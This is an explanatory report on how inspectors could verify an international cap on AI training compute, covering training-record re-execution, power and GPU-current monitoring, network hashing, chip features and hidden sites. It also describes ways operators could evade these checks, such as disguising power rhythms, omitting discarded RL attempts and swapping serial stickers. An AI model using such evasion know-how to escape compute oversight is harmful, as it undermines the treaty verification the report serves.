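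A developer might also divide one prohibited run into several legal ones, each supposedly starting from a new model. Shavit would require every run to start from parameters produced by a known random generator, so the inspector could tell if a "new" model had already been trained. Under a treaty that allowed further training of existing models, the developer would instead have to show the record for the earlier model too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes similar restrictions on acceptable records, for example that code declared as training code should be recognisably structured as such, and that a model in large-scale use should have a declared training history.

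These defences have not been proved secure, and Choi and colleagues describe theirs as an opening proposal. They could miss a modest amount of undeclared data in a few segments. That would be serious if the concern were a hidden instruction in the model, but less so for a limit on computation, because training on a little extra data takes only a little extra computation. Inspectors also have an advantage because the developer must commit to its record before it knows which tests they will use. Shavit notes that they could keep some of their methods secret, as nuclear inspectors do.

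The system by Su and colleagues relies partly on a deposit that the company doing the training loses if the checks fail, which should make cheating unprofitable. This makes sense when a customer hires a company to train a model, but it would do little to deter a government that considered a prohibited model vital to its security.

### Reinforcement learning

A developer can commit to a collection of text before pre-training starts. Nobody can know reinforcement learning data in advance, because the model writes its attempts during training. The model may also use a website, program or human rater that would respond differently the next time. Shavit left this problem open in March 2023, and Choi and colleagues say their method doesn't apply to reinforcement learning.

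As a partial remedy, the developer could record each batch of attempts, responses and scores before training on it, and submit a hash of the record. An inspector could then take the recorded batch as given and check that it led to the declared change in the parameters. The inspector could also rerun the saved model with the recorded random seeds to reproduce a few of the attempts. But if an outside website had supplied a response, the inspector would have to trust the log or get a copy from the website's owner.

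Discarded attempts are harder to check. Suppose the developer in the earlier example, who trained on a tenth of the attempts, deletes the other nine tenths from the record. The declared total falls from 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to 4 × 10^22, well below the proposed limit on post-training. If the discarded attempts did not influence the adjustments, every segment the inspector re-ran would still match. The inspector would have to look for the missing computation in the data centre's chip-hours.

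### The data, the code and a place to run them

Inspectors can't repeat training without the parameters, the code and the data, which developers have good reasons to protect. Shavit proposes doing the check on a cluster of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. The developer would first submit only hashes of the files, and later bring the files themselves to the cluster. Inspectors would learn whether the record passed without taking the files away.

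Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". The developer's government would worry that the machines leaked secrets, and the inspector's government would worry that they had been rigged to approve false records. The cluster must also be large enough. Just loading the 840 gigabytes needed to resume training the 70-billion-parameter model would take the memory of eleven H100s. If the developer used chips that nobody else could buy, the inspectors might have no suitable machines.

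Cryptographers are working on proofs that would let a developer show it did a calculation without revealing the inputs, but proofs of training are still slow. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that took 22 minutes for a single batch of 16 inputs on an older image model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports a proof for a language model with 13 billion parameters in 131 seconds. It is faster because it proves a property of the finished model, such as how well it predicts chosen text, and not the training itself. The proof takes the same amount of work however many training steps the developer ran, so it can't help an inspector count them.

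### Signed records made during training

Developers could make fewer mistakes and have fewer chances to cheat if the training platform created the record automatically. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues built a small platform of this kind in *AIBoMGen* (2026). The user uploads a dataset, a model and settings. The platform runs the training in a closed environment, records the inputs, settings, software and results, and computes a hash of each file. It then adds a digital signature, which anyone can use to check that the record came from the platform and hasn't changed since.

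Tests of the platform used a computer with one Nvidia RTX 3060, a consumer graphics card. The longest training runs took an average of 231 seconds. Creating the record added about 0.4 seconds to these runs and about the same to 13-second runs, so the added time doesn't seem to grow with the length of training. The platform detected unauthorised changes to any of the recorded files.

This is far from a training run on a thousand H100s. The platform handles only simple classification and prediction tasks in one software framework, TensorFlow, and users can't run their own code. That restriction makes the record trustworthy, because users' code could interfere with the recording. Large developers write much of their own training software, so they would have to get it approved or use special hardware that protects the recorder from it.

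The signature also doesn't prove that an entry is true. Vandendriessche and colleagues assume that the platform is trustworthy and that nobody has stolen its signing key. If a government controlled both the platform and the key, a signed record would be little more reliable than that government's own declaration. For a treaty, the oversight body would need to control the key or inspect the recording system. Inspectors would still want to re-run some segments, but they could start with a record that is much harder for the developer to edit.

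### What a passed check proves

If the sampled segments pass, the inspector has good evidence that the declared record could have produced the declared model. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of segments checked, the tolerance and the defences against false records. The inspector can also compare hashes to check that the declared model is the same file as the one the developer uses.

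The developer could still have carried out a prohibited run in secret, alongside the legal run it declared. The record of the legal run would pass inspection because it was true. The 1,000 H100s in the example would have time for two more runs of the same size before the next update of the chip register. Inspectors would therefore also need evidence of everything else the chips did, which they could perhaps get by matching declared work to hashed records of all the data centre's traffic.

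## Can monitoring show that a declared data centre does no unreported training?

Between two updates of the chip register, 1,000 H100s provide 90,000 chip-days. Suppose the operator declares 28,000 chip-days for a legal training run, 50,000 for answering chatbot users, and 12,000 for repairs and idle time. Re-execution can confirm the training run. A secret run of 10^24 FLOP would need 29,000 chip-days, and the operator could take them from the 62,000 that nobody has checked.

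Inspectors therefore have to account for all the computation at the site without relying on the operator's word:

capacity of the chips = declared work + idle time + undeclared work

Inspectors need to be more precise at larger sites. At a site with 1,000 chips, the secret run would use about a third of the quarter's capacity. At one with 100,000 chips, it would use 0.3%, so inspectors who had accounted for 99% of the capacity could still have missed three such runs.

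### Six layers of evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* groups the possible evidence into six layers:

| Layer | What inspectors would examine | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Each chip's log of its own work | The operator has the chips, and rival states may distrust their makers |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment |
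| Physical sensors | Power use, heat and similar signals | Inspectors have to infer the computation from outside |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | A loyal team may stay silent |
| Interviews | Answers from staff | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Whatever the agencies can collect | Other states can't easily check it |

Each monitoring layer is meant to be enough by itself once fully developed, so using several gives inspectors another chance to catch a violation that one layer misses. If three layers each missed a violation 30% of the time and failed independently, all three would miss it 2.7% of the time. Failures may not be independent, though, because a technician with access to the power meter may also have access to the network equipment.

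The layers that depend on staff and intelligence agencies also apply to undeclared sites. The first three layers in the table need equipment on site, and none is ready to withstand a determined state. The framework was designed for thousands of chips running for several months, whereas 1,000 H100s can reach the MIRI cap in one month. Sensors and network taps suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing, but at a very large data centre that share could exceed the cap.

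Article VII of the MIRI draft lets the oversight body combine most of these methods. States would accept continuous checks on total chip use at every declared site. The checks could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, features built into the chips, declarations of all work, re-running work at the oversight body's own facility, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. The body could adjust the checks based on how likely a site was to do AI work and how sensitive it was for national security.

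If the available methods couldn't give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would verify that they stayed off. Applied strictly in the first years of an agreement, while the monitoring technology is immature, this rule could close many data centres whose operators had done nothing wrong.

The oversight body could also limit what the chips can do. For instance, slower connections between them would hamper training more than running finished models. This may not work for long, because *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 proposed mechanisms, cites research in which large-scale training needed about a hundredth of the usual communication between chips.

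### Inspectors and cameras

Inspectors can count chips, compare serial numbers with the register and examine the seals on monitoring equipment. If they visit during construction, they can compare the building with its plans to check for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. Data centres usually have security cameras already, but a treaty would need cameras that reveal tampering, so that inspectors could trust footage recorded between visits.

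Ansari rates physical inspection as usable now, with labour as the main constraint. But an inspector looking at a rack can't tell whether it is training a prohibited model or answering chatbot users. Inspectors and cameras can establish that the declared chips are present and that nobody has moved them or bypassed the meter. They can also confirm that chips are off, since a switched-off hall draws very little power.

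### Looking for training in the power supply

When many chips train a model together, they calculate for part of each step and then exchange results before starting the next one. Their power use falls by around 30% during the exchange. A step takes roughly a second, so the whole building's power use rises and falls about once a second. Chips that answer users' questions don't rise and fall in power use together, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

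Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether an inspector could detect the rhythm of training in a data centre's power use with a single meter on the building's supply. They simulated a data centre in five-minute stretches. In one version, a large training run accounted for 90% of the peak power, with four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs in the background. In the compliant version, a chatbot service replaced the large run.

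The rhythm of a real training run drifts, for example when a chip overheats and the others have to wait for it. A simple test for a steady rhythm detected 98% of simulated runs that had no drift, 59% of those with a little drift and 23% of those with more. Kimpson and colleagues used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave searches that follows a signal as its frequency changes. They set the alarm so that 1% of five-minute observations with no unreported training would trigger it. The method detected every run at low and moderate drift, and 96% at the highest drift they tried. This was within four percentage points of the theoretical best, so better analysis of the same readings would add little.

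The meter can be fairly basic, but it must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. It must also sit between the chips and any equipment that smooths the building's power draw, which some operators may install to help the electricity grid.

Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm, at 46 settings. At 43 of these, the method still detected at least 95% of the runs from a single observation. The strongest disguise they found hid 73% of the five-minute observations, but in trials with a language model of 30 million parameters, training with it took 93% more computation to reach the same result. If the same were true for a run at the cap, it would take 56 days on 1,000 H100s instead of 29. The 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples is more than 2,000 times larger than the one in these trials, so the extra computation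 it would need could be quite different.

In April 2026 Ansari knew of no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. The October paper gives some, but they come from simulated data. The training half of the simulation uses published measurements of real hardware. Kimpson and colleagues built the chatbot half themselves and haven't compared it with a real service. If the power use of real services is more rhythmic than in the simulation, honest operators will trigger more false alarms than the paper's rates suggest.

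The MIRI draft permits training below the cap, which also makes monitoring harder. Finding a large training run is strong evidence of a false declaration if the site declared only a chatbot service, but if it declared a legal run, the same signal may only confirm what the operator has already reported. The method can't measure how large a run is or identify which run a signal comes from.

### Three false alarms a day

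A false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute period would give an honest site about three false alarms a day, because a day contains 288 such periods. The chance of a day without any is 0.99^288, which is less than 6%. An oversight body monitoring 500 such sites would receive more than 1,400 false alarms a day, far too many to investigate one by one.

A site with a secret training run would trigger many more alarms than a compliant site. An undisguised run would set off the alarm in at least 276 of the 288 periods, and a run that escaped detection in 73% of periods would still set it off in about 78. Inspectors should therefore look at the readings over hours or days before they accuse anyone.

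Kimpson and colleagues combine the readings by multiplication. For each five-minute period they calculate p, the share of honest periods that would look at least as suspicious, and turn it into a factor:

factor = 1 / (2 × √p)

A period in the most suspicious 1% gives a factor of 5, and an ordinary one with p = 0.5 gives about 0.7. The inspector multiplies the factors and raises the alarm when the product passes 1,000. Five periods in a row from the top 1% would trigger it, since 5^5 is 3,125. At an honest site, the factors average about 1, so the product does not tend to grow. If the periods are independent, the chance that it ever passes 1,000 is at most 0.1%, however long the inspector watches.

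In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, this test raised three false alarms. Against the strongest disguise, it caught 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. However, 100,000 H100s could reach the cap in little more than six hours. Most of the runs still undetected after a day would probably stay undetected even over months, because the evidence did not grow on average in 25 of the 200 simulated runs.

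The assumption that the periods are independent may fail in a real building. A chip's power-management system can produce a steady cycle in power use, and so can a large batch of repetitive work with a finished model. If a site that was doing no unreported training had such a cycle, one suspicious period would follow another and the product could pass 1,000 within half an hour. Inspectors could reduce this risk by calibrating the test on the site's normal power use, but they would have to be sure that the operator wasn't training during the calibration.

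If independence held and inspectors restarted the test every morning at 500 sites, they would get about one false alarm every two days. A small team could handle that by asking the operator for records from the period and re-running part of the declared work.

### Comparing a chip's current with its declared work

An inspector could also check whether a chip's activity looks like the work its operator declared. Kimpson (2026) tested this approach in November in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. Earlier studies had given a computer program labelled examples of training and other work to learn from. They were 97% to 98% accurate, but detection fell as low as 43% against a disguise that the examples did not include. Kimpson used only recordings of permitted work and flagged anything that looked different.

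The experiment measured the electric current going into one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, for 23.4 hours. At different times the chip was idle, ran or trained a language model with 168 million parameters, or did other calculations. The check flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including five kinds of disguised training. On a separate test day it caught all 188 short episodes of training hidden among declared work, with a median delay of three seconds.

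It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, a chip would cause nearly three false alarms a day, and a site with 1,000 separately monitored chips would have about 2,700 a day. One alarm is too few for a reliable estimate, and the chip was idle for most of those hours. It produced text for less than half an hour without a false alarm, which is too short a time to rule out a true rate as high as six an hour while producing text.

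An alarm also doesn't show what the undeclared work was. Hidden training, open training and ordinary scientific calculations got similar scores, and the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI. Under an agreement that required operators to declare everything, these alarms would be correct, but the cause might be a physics simulation that an operator forgot to declare. Kimpson compares them to anomalies in nuclear inspections, which lead to an investigation but don't by themselves prove a violation.

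The recordings of permitted work need as much care as the monitoring. When the recordings left out idle time, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, a mistake that inspectors would notice at once. Training during the recording is more dangerous, because the monitor can then miss later training. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording and occasionally run known training to test the alarm. They would also need recordings from several days, because a monitor based on a single day's recording flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days.

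All the declared work in this experiment came from one small model on one chip. A commercial data centre might run dozens of models for thousands of customers, and inspectors would need a recording of each kind of work. Kimpson did not test how the method performs as the number of kinds grows.

### How much computation the total energy can rule out

Total energy use can, in principle, put an upper limit on the size of a hidden run:

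energy available for hidden work = measured energy − energy needed for declared work

A thousand H100s running for a full quarter use about 3,000 megawatt-hours, and a training run at the cap uses about 970. If the estimate for the declared work is uncertain by 10% of the total, about 300 megawatt-hours remain unexplained, enough for about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, well below the cap. At a site with 100,000 chips, the same 10% would be enough for about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, or thirty times the cap.

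The meter measures energy use well, but how much energy the declared work needed is harder to know, because that depends on how efficiently the operator ran that work. In a related 2026 paper, Kimpson, Baker and Graham describe the resulting limit on hidden computation as weak against an operator who is trying to cheat, but much tighter once inspectors can re-run the declared work. Power measurement and re-execution are therefore worth much more together than either is alone.

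### Recording network traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes recording everything that passes between the data centre and the outside world. A device on each cable would compute hashes of the data and send only the hashes to the inspectors, while the operator stored the data. The inspectors would later pick some hashes, and the operator would have to bring the matching data to a secure facility and show that the declared work accounts for it. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

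Neither side would have to trust a processor supplied by the other. The design uses optical splitters, which passively divide the light in a fibre-optic cable, to give each side its own copy of the signals. The operator can confirm that only hashes reach the inspectors, and the inspectors can confirm that the operator hasn't altered the hashes.

However, the devices record what leaves the building, not what the chips calculate. An operator could train a prohibited model and keep it inside, and the traffic would not directly reveal it. This is a serious gap because the training itself would break the limit. The design could still make a secret model much less useful to its owner. The design also assumes that data can leave only through the monitored cables, so inspectors would have to verify that the building was otherwise isolated.

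Some data could escape even through the monitored cables, because re-running a chatbot doesn't always reproduce its answers exactly. In the paper's worst case, a data centre with 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits a second. At that rate, leaking a one-terabyte model would take less than three days, and leaking the 140-gigabyte model from the earlier examples would take about eight hours. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would greatly reduce the leak.

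Recorders inside the data centre could provide more direct evidence by sampling the data that chips exchange. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that the fastest connections are often proprietary or in the same package as the chip, so recording all of them would require new hardware. If the data is encrypted, inspectors would also need the key.

### What the chips could report themselves

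A chip has the most direct access to its own work. If inspectors could trust its log, they wouldn't have to infer anything from power or traffic. Some of the necessary features are already on sale, while others are little more than ideas:

| Feature | State of development | What a treaty would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Counters for operations, memory use and power | Built into the H100 | Protection from tampering, since engineers designed them for debugging |
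| Start-up checks that accept only approved system software | Built into the H100 | Resistance to an owner with physical access |
| Confidential computing, which shields code and data from the chip's owner | Built into the H100 | Secure support for jobs spread over thousands of chips |
| Signed certificates showing how a chip produced a model | Limited prototype | A way to stop the operator from leaving certificates out |
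| Tamper-resistant meter for total FLOP | Designs without a working prototype | Development and new chips |
| Separate processor, in a sealed case, that checks all data entering and leaving the chip | Design | Years of work on physical security |
| Chips that stop working unless someone renews their licence | Design | Development, and agreement on who controls the licences |
| Training that starts only after several governments approve it cryptographically | Concept | Nearly everything |

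The information on certificates comes from *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, and most of the rest from Ansari. The meter for total FLOP would help most with a compute cap. Ansari cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into widespread use. If chip companies started at the end of 2026, most data centres would have the meters between 2032 and the end of 2034. If training algorithms become three times as efficient each year, an unchanged cap would by 2032 permit models that would have needed about 400 times the capped amount of training compute in 2026.

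Existing security features may not withstand a government that owns the chips. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the relevant technologies, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Some flaws can't be repaired once a chip has left the factory, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Ansari argues that a treaty only needs chips that show when someone has broken into them, not chips that are impossible to break into. Even a state with an excellent laboratory couldn't plausibly open and alter thousands of chips one at a time. A hidden flaw added during design or manufacturing would be more worrying, because it would affect every chip in a production run. American and Chinese inspectors would both have reason to worry about this in chips from the other country.

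### From the laboratory to a working data centre

None of the three monitoring methods from 2026 was tested in a working data centre. The power test used simulated readings, and the current test used one chip. The traffic recorder's only trial was a software simulation that handled 39 megabits a second, while a single cable at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100,000 megabits a second.

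Simpler forms of monitoring are already in use. Cloud companies record chip-hours, power use and network traffic for billing and fraud detection. Ansari reports that programs trained on data such as the records of a computing cluster at MIT identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But the users in those records weren't trying to hide anything, and an operator under a treaty might be. The UK AI Security Institute ran a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology, that used confidential computing to run safety tests on AI models without exposing confidential material. The pilot is useful experience for examining a declared model, but such tests don't show what else a data centre's chips are doing.

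A better trial would measure power and traffic at a cooperative data centre for several months. A separate team would start training runs without telling the inspectors when. The inspectors would later count the runs they missed and the alarms they couldn't explain. The results would probably be worse than in the simulations, but the oversight body would know how many inspectors it needed to follow up the alarms.

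## Can training at undeclared sites be found?

Inspectors can re-run a training record or install a power meter only at a site they know about. An operator with 1,000 undeclared H100s in a former warehouse could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP there in 29 days while inspectors confirmed every figure in its declaration.

Additional forms would not reveal undeclared sites. The oversight body could ask every state to sign a statement that it has no other sites, but a state with a secret data centre would sign it too. The statement might still be useful later, because anyone who found the data centre could show that the state had lied. To find it, inspectors need evidence that doesn't come from the state's own filings.

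### Three tasks and eight proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the work of checking a compute limit into three tasks: keeping monitored sites compliant, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing chips that are elsewhere. If the second task succeeds, a thorough search for hidden chips is needed only once, when the agreement begins, because nobody can add to the hidden stock afterwards.

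They compared eight proposals. Four set a cap: the MIRI draft, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, and Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues' plan for an AI "pause button". The other four are studies of verification: *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the earlier report by Scher and Thiergart, a report led by Akash Wasil, and one led by Ben Harack. The table shows how many types of measure each proposal includes for each task.

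| Proposal | Prohibited above | Monitored sites (of 15) | New chips (of 11) | Hidden chips (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 11 | 9 | 6 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Scher and Thiergart | No cap | 11 | 6 | 7 |
| Harack and colleagues | No cap | 9 | 3 | 5 |
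| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | No cap | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Wasil and colleagues | No cap | 2 | 4 | 4 |

All eight plans cover monitored sites and new chips, but those by Aguirre and by Al Ramiah and colleagues include no way to find hidden sites. This matters less for Aguirre's plan because its cap is 10^27 FLOP, which a secret site with 10,000 H100s would need about eight years to reach. The same site would reach the 10^25 FLOP threshold in Al Ramiah and colleagues' "pause button" plan in only 29 days.

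### How many chips are unaccounted for?

Koopmanschap and Barten take their figures on the world's chips from Epoch AI's public databases. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, Epoch AI had located the data centres that house 15%, or about 3 million. It had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them small known companies and some unknown.

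The 15% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because Epoch AI was looking only for large data centres, using permits, company documents and satellite images. A treaty would start with declarations from owners, most of whom have no reason to hide. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't tell inspectors where it is. A company could be on the list of identified owners and still declare only 49,000 of its 50,000 chips.

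Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the 4.5 million chips still unaccounted for, leaving on the order of a million. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A million H100s in one place could perform 10^24 FLOP in 42 minutes, but there is no evidence that such a cluster exists.

The bound is also uncertain. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected a mistake in how it subtracted chips belonging to the cloud company Oracle, which had inflated the "other" category by around a million H100-equivalents. If the 20.2 million figure predates that correction, there are fewer untraced chips than it implies. Either way, the error for this one company was as large as the entire remainder that inspectors would be trying to explain.

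### Following chips from the factory

New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC makes most advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could log each chip at the factory, follow it through testing and packaging, and confirm that it is installed at a monitored site. If a factory refused to cooperate, the parties could demand that it stop production.

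Koopmanschap and Barten consider this technically sufficient for new chips today, even under a much lower cap. A secret factory for frontier chips would currently be too large and complex to build. If building one became possible, it would still be easier to find than the data centres it supplied.

Supply-chain records can show that 500 chips left a factory and never arrived at a monitored site, but not where the chips went. They help much less with chips that changed hands before tracking began, and that older stock is growing quickly. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, doubling every nine months. When sales grow steadily at that rate, the total ever sold doubles about as fast, so starting to track chips nine months later would roughly double the untracked capacity.

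### Looking from outside

Satellite analysts identify data centres mainly by their cooling equipment, since nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. A large site needs cooling towers or big water-cooled chillers, which are unusual on a building of its size. Smaller sites can use the same equipment as a supermarket. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions with the chip-days that a run at the MIRI cap requires:

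| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible outside | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 9.5 months |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts but might miss smaller ones. A site just below that size could train a prohibited model every three or four days.

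The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, who built a program to classify satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four of the smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Since the sample had no data centres between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, the real limit could be anywhere in that range. Intelligence agencies, with better images and more analysts, might do better.

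On the other hand, nobody in the sample was known to be hiding. A site with 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres. Few American commercial buildings that small have a cooling tower, but 43% of those above 18,500 square metres do. An operator could put the chips in a corner of a large factory, where a cooling tower wouldn't look unusual. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out if a state is determined to conceal them. Aircraft could take more detailed pictures, but the state could refuse to let them fly over.

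Electricity companies could search their records for customers whose use is high and constant day and night. The search might be manageable for sites using 10 megawatts. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that there were 335 to 1,325 data centres of that size worldwide, which was probably an undercount. Inspectors would also have to rule out smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines. US officials had identified 137 such mines, with an average capacity of 75 megawatts. A hidden site using 0.1 megawatts would be harder to find because it would resemble millions of ordinary American businesses.

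Training makes a chip cluster's power draw rise and fall about once a second, which could in principle distinguish it from a smelter. But Kimpson and colleagues' method needs a meter between the chips and any equipment that smooths the power supply, and the owner of a secret site could install such equipment to hide the pattern from meters outside. The owner could also generate electricity on site, or the government could order the electricity company not to disclose the site's electricity use.

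Other remote methods have similar gaps. Most of the distinctive traffic in a training run passes between chips inside the building, so intercepting the site's internet connection might reveal very little. Sensors for vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions could help confirm that an underground site exists, but someone has to place them nearby, which requires knowing roughly where to look.

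### Staff, interviews and intelligence agencies

People can disclose a site that has no visible signature at all. The chance that someone does so depends heavily on how many know about it:

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − chance per person)^(number of people)

Suppose each person who knows about an undeclared site has a 1% chance per year of contacting the oversight body, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report within a year is 87% if 200 people know and less than 10% if ten do. The 1% is only an illustration, and a government would choose its staff for loyalty. But a large project is hard to staff entirely with loyal people, because builders, electricians and chip suppliers know about the site as well as researchers.

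*Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts whistleblower programmes among the layers closest to ready, since they need no new technology, but calls their effectiveness unclear, for the reason the formula suggests.

With interviews, inspectors don't have to wait for someone to come forward. They could ask staff at declared laboratories where former colleagues now work, and look into cases where several specialists had left for an employer nobody could describe. The monitoring of researchers' employment in the MIRI draft would help with this. But inspectors can interview only people they can identify and reach, and some of those people will lie convincingly. Better lie detection might help, though a government could also use it against dissidents.

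National intelligence agencies can recruit sources, intercept messages and break into computer networks without the suspected state's permission. They could probably find some sites that nobody else would, but outsiders can't estimate how many, because the agencies don't publish their success rates. Their findings are also hard to use as evidence. If the United States told the oversight body about a secret Chinese site, proving the claim might expose the source, and other members would have little reason to believe it without proof.

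These methods work much better together. Analysts can't pick out a site with 1,000 chips among all the similar roofs in a country. But if a supplier's invoice pointed to one industrial estate, they could examine a few dozen roofs and ask for the electricity records for those addresses. If they still suspected a site, a party could request a challenge inspection, which takes place at short notice.

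### The 16-chip rule

The MIRI draft makes an inspector's job easier by regulating possession of chips. Nobody may keep a concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. An inspector who finds 200 H100s in an unregistered basement has already found a violation and doesn't have to work out whether the chips have been training a model, running a chatbot or sitting idle.

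Without this rule, the owner could erase the chips and claim that they had only run a chatbot. The rule also gives chip dealers and electricians a simple test for whether something is wrong. The limit is measured in computing capacity, so the number of chips allowed falls as chips improve. If a new chip is four times as fast as an H100, the limit is four of the new chips instead of 16 H100s.

However, the rule applies to sites far smaller than outsiders can detect. At about one kilowatt per chip, seventeen H100s draw about 17 kilowatts, and satellites reliably detect only sites more than 500 times larger. The draft relies on the other methods to find the smaller sites. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence services and domestic police combine sales records, mandatory reports, power monitoring and whistleblowers.

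Larger sites within that gap are more dangerous because they could reach the cap sooner. A site with seventeen H100s would take nearly five years, during which the owner might lose interest or get caught. A site with 5,000 would take six days. The oversight body should concentrate on sites with at least several hundred chips and leave smaller ones to national police.

### What chip smuggling shows

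The best evidence on how well people can hide AI chips comes from smugglers, who have been getting around American restrictions on chip sales to China for years. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of the country's computing capacity. Indictments and news investigations account for nearly 300,000, so more than half of the median estimate has not been publicly documented.

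Such figures are uncertain. For an earlier estimate, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers' claims about their stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

China could join an agreement and list every restricted chip on its territory, even the smuggled ones, because smuggling them broke American law, not the treaty. But outsiders couldn't check the list properly. The manufacturer's records would place the smuggled chips in Malaysia or Thailand, so if China left out 100,000 of them, no foreign sales record would reveal the omission.

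In late September 2026 American prosecutors charged Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles, with smuggling more than $300 million of hardware. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), the indictment includes an order for 27 H100 servers for $7.6 million. A packing list gave their destination as Kuala Lumpur, but an alleged accomplice later wrote in an email that all 27 had gone to China. At eight chips per server, that is 216 H100s, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in four and a half months. Satellite images would not have revealed a site of that size, but investigators traced the shipment through ordinary bank records and emails.

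A larger case shows how smugglers can defeat an inspection. In the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, prosecutors accuse three men, including Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server company Super Micro, of diverting servers to China. On paper, about $2.5 billion worth of servers went to OBON, a company in Bangkok, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. The conspirators allegedly used a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers from the real servers and put them on dummy servers for compliance officers to find. An inspector who only compared stickers with the register would have found no discrepancy.

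A simpler check was whether OBON had enough data-centre capacity for that many servers. They would have needed about 100 megawatts, which OBON did not have, and the whole country had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation. Officials say Nvidia should have noticed. Nvidia replies that a start-up's plans for growth are not a warning sign. A treaty inspector wouldn't have to settle that argument, because the inspector can compare a declared site's power supply with its chips on the day the chips arrive.

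Trade statistics can also reveal diversion. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the price in the Lui indictment, the difference would buy about 90,000 H100s. The comparison shows roughly how large the trade is and one route it takes, but not where any of the servers ended up.

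Following up a suspicion can take much longer than a training run. The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company, in 2024 and inspected it in June 2025, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. The inspection came at least five months after the investigation began, which is long enough for 1,000 H100s to reach the cap five times. The two US departments involved have announced no charges against the company, but say they have charged 17 people in six other smuggling investigations.

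### Rented chips in other countries

A developer that can't buy chips may be able to rent them. As the United States tightened its controls on chip exports, companies built data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, partly to sell computing time to Chinese customers. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that this appeared to be legal because the chips never entered China.

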